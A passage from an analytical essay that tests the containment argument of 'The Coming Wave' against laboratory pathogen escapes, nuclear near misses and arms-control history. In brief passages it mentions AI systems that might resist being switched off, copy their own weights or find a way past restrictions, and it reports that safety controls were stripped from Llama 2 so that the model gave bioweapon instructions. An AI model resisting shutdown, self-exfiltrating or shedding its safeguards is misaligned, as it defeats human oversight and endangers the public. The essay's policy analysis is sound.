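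The difference matters because, in a trial, researchers would have given people the virus themselves. No laboratory barrier would have failed, and better seals or stricter procedures would not have stopped the virus. Rozo and Gronvall point out that even if it was an accident, laboratories in 1977 worked on influenza without modern biosafety rules. They conclude that a laboratory accident has probably never caused a global epidemic.

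Furmanski replied in *The 1977 H1N1 Influenza Virus Reemergence Demonstrated Gain-of-Function Hazards* that the distinction between a leak and a failed vaccine trial matters little. The virus came from a laboratory and started an epidemic that no one intended. A failed vaccine trial would illustrate Suleyman's point about good intentions going wrong at least as well as a leak, but it doesn't belong in a list of failures at high-security laboratories.

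Vaccine production has caused other large outbreaks. In 1955 Cutter Laboratories in California sold polio vaccine containing live virus, which left 164 people with severe paralysis and killed ten. In 2019 a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released *Brucella* bacteria in its waste gas. By the end of November 2020, officials had recorded 10,528 cases. Suleyman could have used either outbreak to show that well-meant work can do harm, and their origins are much clearer than the 1977 flu's.

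### Whether the failures are growing

Suleyman and Bhaskar's three cases give little support to their claim that a technology's "failure modes escalate." The outbreak that spread furthest came first, and none of the viruses was newly created. Their argument that worse is to come rests more on gain-of-function research, which they describe as deliberately engineering pathogens to be more lethal or more infectious. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that scientists sometimes use the term for any experiment that gives an organism a new property, such as engineering microbes to make human insulin. The controversy is about the narrower kind, such as the work in which two research teams found that a few changes were enough to let H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals.

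Researchers enhance viruses partly to prepare vaccines before a dangerous virus appears in nature. Furmanski argues that this makes the 1977 flu more relevant, because vaccine laboratories would receive the enhanced viruses, creating more chances for one to escape. An enhanced virus could also be far deadlier than the 1977 flu, which was mild and to which older people had some immunity. Al-Sibai reports in *Former Google Exec Warns AI Could Create a Deadly Plague* that Suleyman said on a 2023 podcast that his darkest scenario was people experimenting with engineered pathogens that turn out, by accident or design, to be more transmissible.

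An accident could now happen in more places. The world had only a few known BSL-4 laboratories in the 1980s and about 69 by 2022, including those under construction. Koblentz told the Senate that this growth was raising the risk of accidents. AI may also increase the number of people who can do experiments. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) quotes a former official who says AI helps people with limited experience carry them out, though the article adds that the work still takes a huge amount of manual effort.

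It is much harder to establish whether accidents have become more common. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.73 accidental or deliberate exposures a year, but warn that all such figures are "extremely tentative". *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that every existing list is incomplete, partly because laboratories report their own incidents. Dhawan and colleagues found 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024, 56 of which led to cases in the community. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a much higher count, 309 incidents from 2000 to 2021 alone, because that count includes infections that never left the laboratory. Procedural errors by staff accounted for 69 percent of the 309 incidents.

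US laboratories reported 639 releases of dangerous pathogens and toxins to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Furmanski calculates that breaches were happening about twice a week by 2010, but most were inside a laboratory building. Only 11 of the 639 reports involved an infection, and none of the people infected died or infected anyone else.

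That is reassuring about typical accidents, but they are not the main worry. Williams and colleagues argue that the record is biased towards medium-sized events, since the smallest go unnoticed and people dispute the causes of the largest. For COVID-19, for example, the WHO's advisory group considers a natural origin the best-supported explanation, but it cannot exclude a laboratory accident because it has not received all the information it asked for.

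### What happens after an escape

The weapons involved in a nuclear accident limit the damage it can do, unless governments respond with more weapons. The part of the Goldsboro bomb that is still in the ground, for example, cannot multiply. A pathogen copies itself in whatever it infects, so the amount that escapes matters much less. A little contaminated mud from Pirbright was probably enough to start the 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak.

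How far those copies spread depends on the pathogen. In 1979, workers at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter and did not replace it. Anthrax drifted out and killed at least 66 people, most of whom lived or worked within four kilometres. Anthrax hardly ever passes from one person to another, so the accident resembled a chemical leak. SARS does pass between people, but almost everyone it infected became ill, which helped officials find and isolate patients. Dhawan and colleagues suggest that quarantine kept the Beijing outbreak small. The 1977 flu was mild, and a whole generation had no immunity to it. Genetic evidence suggests that it had been out of storage for about a year before anyone detected it.

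Another flu virus nearly had the same chance to spread in 2005, when laboratories in 18 countries received samples of H2N2, a type that had stopped circulating in 1968, in kits for testing their work. The CDC and the WHO told them to destroy the samples. There is usually time to search for a lost bomb, but a virus like this needs to be contained before it infects anyone.

Suleyman and Bhaskar group AI with pathogens. They write that, "unlike an arrow or even a hypersonic missile", AI and biological agents will evolve more cheaply, quickly and autonomously than any earlier technology, and that a single program or genetic change could "alter everything".

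The comparison is loose, because a technology can "evolve" when people improve it as well as when it changes by itself. Another line in the book, "Everything leaks. Everything is copied", is about people imitating each other's work. That fits stolen model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone who has the weights can copy them, but they don't spread by themselves. An AI system acting outside its limits would be closer to an escaped pathogen, since Suleyman and Bhaskar warn that some technologies might "actively resist" attempts to switch them off. A lost bomb isn't much like either, because it stays a single object and can't evade a search.

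## Whether the nuclear record supports the conclusion about AI

A lost bomb may be a poor model for a runaway AI system, but Suleyman needs only a looser comparison, in which nuclear weapons are easier to contain than AI. Whether that comparison supports his conclusion depends partly on why so few states have the bomb and how much anyone can infer from accidents that stopped short of disaster.

### What the reviewers objected to

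Reviewers of *The Coming Wave* have mostly argued about things other than the nuclear record. Mitcham and Fuchs write that professional historians of technology would find the wave metaphor simplistic, and they call many of the proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic." Their main example is the "Apollo program" that Suleyman wants for AI safety. Putting a man on the moon was hard, they say, but making AI safe worldwide is more like ending poverty, which takes more than money and engineering. They find his proposals on government less far-fetched, because European and American lawmakers had already started to regulate AI.

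Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), reviewing the book for the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, consider Suleyman "spot on" about the containment problem but reject his reliance on the nation-state to solve it. They argue that no state can expect to contain Chinese or American advances alone, because almost anyone could eventually use them, and that real cooperation would mean giving up some sovereignty. Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain writing for Air University, thinks the book overstates the threat. Khansa Qureshi (2023), of the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad, finds the ten steps thorough but doubts that anyone can carry them out.

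None of these reviewers examines the nuclear accidents. In Dawn's *Tech's promise & peril* (2024), the former ambassador Maleeha Lodhi repeats the book's account of why nuclear weapons are an exception without adding to it. Gregory, in *The Coming Wave book review*, comes closer. He disputes what he takes to be Suleyman's claim that nuclear weapons are the only technology anyone has successfully restricted, and he lists guns, cars, chemical weapons and crossbows as things that regulation has made less harmful. This is a little unfair, because Suleyman does discuss other partial successes. But Gregory also notices that Suleyman uses "containment" to mean the complete removal of a technology at the start of the book and something close to regulation by the end.

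The objections below about accidents and near misses come from scholarship on nuclear weapons. That scholarship is not about Suleyman, and none of the reviewers applies it to his argument.

### Why so few states have the bomb

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Carl Robichaud, who makes grants on nuclear security, lists them in Hear This Idea's *Carl Robichaud on Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War*. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he could imagine 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states by the 1970s.

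Thefts and losses of nuclear material could spread nuclear weapons further if someone collected enough of it, but so far the amounts have been small. States reported 12 thefts or losses of highly enriched uranium between 1993 and 2018. The total was far too little for a bomb a tenth as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

Kennedy's pessimism was common at the time. According to *How Dangerous?* (Gavin, 2020), most American policymakers in the early 1960s regretted the spread of nuclear weapons but thought they could do little about it. Some, including Secretary of State Dean Rusk, suggested responding by giving the bomb to friendly countries such as India and Japan. After China's first test in October 1964, President Lyndon Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defense secretary, what to do. The committee considered everything from attacking other countries'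 nuclear programmes to helping allies build their own. It recommended making nonproliferation a much higher priority, using every policy short of preventive attack. Johnson pushed the change through, and it laid the groundwork for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

This history counts against the idea that technologies always spread. In 1963, well-informed people could have written a chapter about the bomb called "Containment Is Not Possible" and been wrong, at least about how many states would acquire it.

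Suleyman can fairly reply that he never meant only the number of states with nuclear weapons, since his definition of containment also covers a technology's consequences. By that definition, Goldsboro was a failure of containment. But nuclear accidents suggest that AI will have accidents too, even if only a few careful owners have it, and not that everyone will have it.

Researchers still disagree about why the early forecasts failed. In *Atomic Obsession* (2009), political scientist John Mueller argues that nuclear weapons are not very useful, and that most leaders who considered building them came to see them as dangerous, distasteful, costly and likely to upset neighbouring countries. He gives antiproliferation policy little credit, since most countries might have held back anyway. Gavin is more cautious and says it is hard to prove or disprove that costly American policies prevented a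 nuclear tragedy. Mueller may also underrate deterrence, whose effects are hard to measure because they consist of wars that did not happen.

Suleyman puts more weight on deliberate policy, complexity and expense. But Great Decisions (2026), an annual guide from the Foreign Policy Association, describes nuclear technology as relatively cheap and easy by now, and says that countries hold back voluntarily because they feel safer that way.

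The reason nuclear weapons stayed rare matters for AI. If expense kept them rare, falling costs will help AI spread. If they stayed rare because few governments had much use for them, the outlook for containing AI is worse, because almost everyone has a use for AI. Mueller is much less worried about nuclear weapons than Suleyman is, yet his account may be the best support for Suleyman's conclusion. Only the explanation that governments chose restraint offers much hope, since they might choose it again.

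In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) makes a point about other weapons that is similar to Mueller's. He argues that governments found it easier to ban chemical and biological weapons because some powerful countries thought they had more effective weapons of other kinds. Autonomous weapons look more useful, so he expects some powerful states to refuse to give them up.

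### Luck or good safeguards

People can read the same near miss in opposite ways. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. One could say that the system included a human check and the check worked, or that a different officer might have believed the warning.

Researchers who study organizations that run hazardous systems have debated this for decades. One group, the high-reliability theorists, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and was impressed by how few serious accidents they had. They argued that an organization can run a hazardous system with almost no serious accidents if its leaders put safety first, build in backups, train staff constantly and learn from mistakes.

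The sociologist Charles Perrow disagreed. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts affect each other in ways operators cannot foresee (complexity) and where one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in (tight coupling). Perrow thought an organization could not combine the on-the-spot improvisation that complexity requires with the strict central control that tight coupling requires. Backups do not solve the problem, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest.

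Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No American bomb had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to support the high-reliability theorists, but Sagan found many more close calls than he had expected. Safety measures had contributed to some of them. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, and pilots who believed that war had started ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them on the runway.

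The B-52 that crashed in Greenland in 1968 better illustrates Perrow's point about backups. Its job was to monitor the early-warning radar at Thule, so that commanders could tell a broken communications link from a Soviet attack. If it had crashed into the base instead of the ice nearby, it could have knocked out the radar and looked like the start of an attack.

Sagan also doubted that the military learned much from such events, because officers had reasons to hide them or to treat them as proof that the safeguards worked. Leaders may be no better informed. Shaw (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons*, complains that a new history by David Holloway relies too much on the views of leaders who wildly overestimated their control over the risk of nuclear war.

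On the other side, the United States did end airborne alert and improve its weapons, though slowly, and decades have since passed without an accidental nuclear explosion. A theory that predicts an accident sooner or later is also hard to refute, because it is consistent with any number of years without one.

Suleyman sounds rather like a high-reliability theorist when he writes about ordinary engineering. He and Bhaskar say that fewer planes crash, cars are safer and computers are more secure than they used to be. He also wants AI developers to be as open about failures as airlines are, according to a book review on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong. Aviation investigators had many crashes to learn from and published what they found, whereas nuclear accidents were rarer and mostly secret. AI systems fail often enough that developers could learn a lot from the failures if companies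 reported them.

### Eighty years without an accidental explosion

The world has gone about 80 years without an accidental nuclear explosion, but this record puts only a loose limit on the annual risk. Suppose the chance of such an explosion is the same every year, *p*. The chance of getting through *n* years without one is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest risk compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that gives 80 years without an explosion a 5% chance. A common shortcut for estimating it is to divide 3 by the number of years, which gives 3/80, or 3.75% a year.

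| Risk per year | Chance of 80 years without an explosion | Chance of at least one in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 45% | 39% |
| 3.75% | 5% | 85% |

The 3.75% figure is only an upper limit, and nothing here suggests that the real annual risk is that high. But the record would be unsurprising at an annual risk of either 0.1% or 1%, and the risk over the next half-century would be about eight times higher at 1%.

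The assumption of a constant rate is certainly wrong. The risk must have been higher when bombers flew around the clock with hydrogen bombs aboard, so an average over 80 years probably overstates the danger from American weapons today. Newer arsenals, about which outsiders know much less, could make the overall risk higher. The calculation also leaves out the risk of a war starting by mistake. Robichaud says on Hear This Idea that nobody should take the absence of nuclear war since 1945 for granted, and he thought the risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

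Suleyman can reasonably say that 80 years without a nuclear catastrophe do not prove that nuclear weapons are under control, but the same record does not prove that they are uncontrolled. Nor does any failure rate for nuclear weapons apply to AI.

### Whether AI is harder to contain

A state that wants a bomb has to enrich uranium or produce plutonium, design a weapon and find a way to deliver it. The materials are physical and hard to make, which gives international inspectors something to monitor. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. A trained model, though, is a set of files. Trager notes that software spreads easily by copying, while large-scale hardware may require a large organization's resources. He still thinks governments can slow the spread of both if they can punish offenders.

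Suleyman recommends using computer security to limit the copying of model weights. The GreaterWrong reviewer doubts that this can work without drastic limits on where anyone may run a model, and asks how developers could reliably stop an AI from copying its own weights.

Demand also differs, since hardly anyone has a peaceful use for a warhead, while businesses and households already pay for AI. In *Chances of averting apocalypse rise!*, Wright (2023) ranks AI and biotechnology as the worst threats to civilization. He grants that 13,000 nuclear warheads might be more destructive, but argues that AI and biotechnology are harder to keep from spreading and can be used by small groups or even individuals. As an example, he cites the technology critic Tristan Harris, who told US senators in September 2023 that his team had needed only $800 and a few hours to strip the safety controls from Llama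 2, a model Meta had released for anyone to download. Harris said the model then gave instructions for a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly answered that the same instructions were on the internet.

These differences make it very plausible that AI is harder to restrict to a few owners, but they also weaken the comparison with nuclear weapons. The more Suleyman stresses that AI is cheap, useful and easy to copy, the less he can learn from a bomb that nearly went off because a plane broke up. That accident depended on cables, pressure switches and a parachute, which have little to do with how software spreads.

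The comparison works better for the organizations involved. Trager argues that developers of many technologies trade safety for performance when they compete, citing the reactor design at Chernobyl and social media algorithms. The US military faced a similar conflict between keeping weapons safe and keeping them ready. If AI companies race each other, Sagan's findings about hidden failures and overconfident managers may apply to them, even though the machines are very different.

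Recent evidence on limiting the spread of AI is mixed. American export controls limit China's access to the best chips from the American company Nvidia. Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces far fewer of them than Nvidia, so this choke point appears to matter.

Chinese companies have also got around the choke point on chips by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of importing them. But Suleyman mostly hoped that choke points would buy time, and an imperfect one can still do that.

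Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are only months behind the strongest public models. American companies have also released open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 2. No government can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it. Nuclear weapons spread more slowly. The Soviet Union built a bomb four years after the United States did, and most countries never built one. So far, only a few organizations have the strongest AI systems, but a lead of a few months does little to limit the spread of AI.

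Accidents may also be harder to prevent with AI. Trager warns that it is difficult to know how autonomous weapons will behave once a military deploys them. Each side would want its systems to be unpredictable so that the enemy could not anticipate their actions, but then even their own designers could not predict them. Fear of falling behind could also lead states to deploy these weapons without enough testing.

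Suleyman's point about autonomy is strongest here. A system that chooses its own steps might find a way past a restriction that its designers thought was secure, whereas the bomb at Goldsboro could not search for a way around its arm/safe switch.

### The treaty as a model

Suleyman's ten steps include a call for "our generation's equivalent of the nuclear treaty", presumably meaning the 1968 treaty or something like it. Worley complains that Suleyman undermines his own call for containment by stressing how often it has failed. The nuclear case looks like an example, because Suleyman uses the same history as both a warning and a model.

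Suleyman can admire the 1968 treaty for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons and still cite Goldsboro as a warning about safety, because the treaty was about who could have the weapons. The states that already had them promised to work towards disarmament, and the others promised not to acquire them. It did not regulate how the US Air Force wired switches or guarded runways. Suleyman cannot, then, expect a similar treaty to prevent accidents among the few who keep the technology. Trager points to a different precedent for that, the coded locks that the United States developed for its weapons and, he says, shared with the Soviet Union.

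Enforcement is a more serious problem. *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review* (Shapiro, 2023) objects that Suleyman proposes an international treaty without saying how anyone would enforce it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has inspectors, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb. Shapiro is also uneasy about a passage in which Suleyman accepts "real censorship, possibly beyond national borders."

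Trager answers this kind of objection by arguing that arms control can work even when states break the rules. The Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons on a large scale. Yet only one state, Syria, has recently claimed to have such weapons, and scientists elsewhere could not admit to working on them. Shapiro himself gives an example of restraint without a treaty. In 2018 a Chinese scientist revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls. He went to prison for three years, and there had been no similar reports by the time of the review in 2023.

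For autonomous weapons, Trager suggests copying the nuclear bargain quite closely. A few states would keep the technology and would therefore have a reason to stop others from getting it, while states that gave it up would receive security guarantees. Gavin's history suggests that rivals can agree to something like this. From the mid-1960s, despite the Cold War, the Americans and Russians worked together to restrain countries such as West Germany, Japan and Yugoslavia. This partly answers Khooshabeh and Underwood, since the two superpowers gave up very little sovereignty, but the model is not very attractive for other states.

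The bargain would be harder to copy for AI in general. Under the nuclear treaty, countries that gave up weapons could receive help with peaceful nuclear technology. Trager notes that some critics think this help led states to start weapons programmes they would not otherwise have had. Peaceful and dangerous uses are much harder to separate with AI, because the same model can write software, design drugs and help an attacker. A promise to share AI's benefits could easily mean sharing the technology that an AI treaty was supposed to restrict.

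Negotiations are also slow. When Trager wrote, governments had been discussing autonomous weapons for eight years and had barely managed to agree on ten more days of talks. Most nations favoured rules, but their support had not produced any. The nuclear treaty came 23 years after the first bomb, when five states already had nuclear weapons.
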